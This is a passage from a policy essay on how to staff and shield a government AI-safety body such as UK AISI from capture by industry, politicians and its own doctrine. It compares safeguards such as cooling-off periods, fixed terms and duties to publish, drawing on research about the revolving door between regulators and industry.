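Open Philanthropy replied that it did not choose the fellows or decide where they worked, and Horizon denied that it was pushing particular policies. Both statements could be true without answering the criticism, because a funder that pays for one kind of expertise increases its supply even if it gives no instructions. The critics showed who paid the fellows but not that any fellow had changed a law. Congressional offices took the fellows because they had few technical staff of their own, and sending the fellows away would not have given those offices neutral experts.

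A state-funded corps would remove the private donor but could make the underlying problem worse, because officials who all attended one government school would have no rivals with different concerns. Under private funding, one foundation can pay for fellows who worry about pathogens and another can pay for fellows who worry about discrimination.

The best protection is to examine candidates on methods rather than opinions. People who disagree about which risks matter can still agree on how to read a log or estimate an error rate. *Reflections on AISI* reports that developers agree on many details of the threat from biological misuse and have defences that the institute can try to break, but that there is "wide disagreement" about whether loss of control is a plausible threat at all. A school could teach about biological misuse much as a medical school teaches infection control. For loss of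 control, it should hire teachers who disagree and have students argue the side they find less convincing.

### Matching safeguards to threats

| Safeguard | Industry | Politicians | The corps's own doctrine | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Strong against favours for a future employer | None | None | Deters recruits, unless the state pays them to wait |
| Fixed-term head | Weak | Protects the head but not the staff | Weak | A poor head stays longer |
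| Statutory footing | Useful if the law gives access to models | Prevents abolition by order, but not starvation | May preserve an outdated definition | Slow to change |
| Mixed entry | May import industry's views | Weak | Strong | Weaker shared identity |
| Outside examiners | Useful if companies do not employ them | Makes it harder to pack an intake | Strong | Examiners have agendas too |
| Duty to publish | Exposes lenient decisions | Exposes interference | Lets critics check the methods | Some results must stay secret |

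Economists who study the revolving door are wary of cooling-off periods, the obvious remedy for it. American law already bars certain bank examiners from taking pay from a bank they recently supervised for one year after they leave their agency. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that stricter limits could put talented people off joining an agency, and that the hope of a better job later may make officials work harder. Lucca and colleagues found that retention among bank regulators was already getting worse. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later, and people with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others.

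A government could reduce the deterrent by paying officials while they wait. If 40 officials earning $180,000 left each year, paying them all for six months would cost $3.6 million a year. The ban should cover companies whose cases the official handled, and those companies' auditors and law firms. The patent examiners joined law firms, so a rule that covered only the inventors' companies would have missed nearly all of them.

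The two American cases show that a statute can help an agency survive but doesn't always stop it from shrinking. CISA, which had one, is smaller but still exists, unlike 18F, which had none. UK AISI is closer to 18F, because it is part of a government office and ministers can move or rename it as they please. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would gain binding regulatory functions, the government's answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), stressed its commitment to scientific research. A law could guarantee the institute's existence and set a minimum budget for several years. Parliament could still repeal that law, but it would have to do so openly.

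A fixed term for the head, like the eight years at Naval Reactors, takes few resources and is easy to understand. In the United States it may also be fragile, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. A fixed term for the head also wouldn't protect the staff, so it would not have prevented the layoffs at 18F.

Some safeguards work against each other. Recruiting from varied backgrounds is the best way to prevent a narrow doctrine, and UK AISI already draws on intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But every recruit from a company brings back some of the ties that a corps is meant to avoid. Former company staff could start in research and stay away from their old employer's cases for two years. The corps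 could also appoint an entry examination panel that includes a statistician, a safety engineer from another industry and a specialist in discrimination, and replace a third of its members each year.

Publication helps against all three threats, but only if outsiders can ask questions about what is published. In July, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet UK AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. It waited almost two months for a reply and was then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. A duty to publish should therefore come with a duty to appear before legislators within a fixed time, say 30 days.
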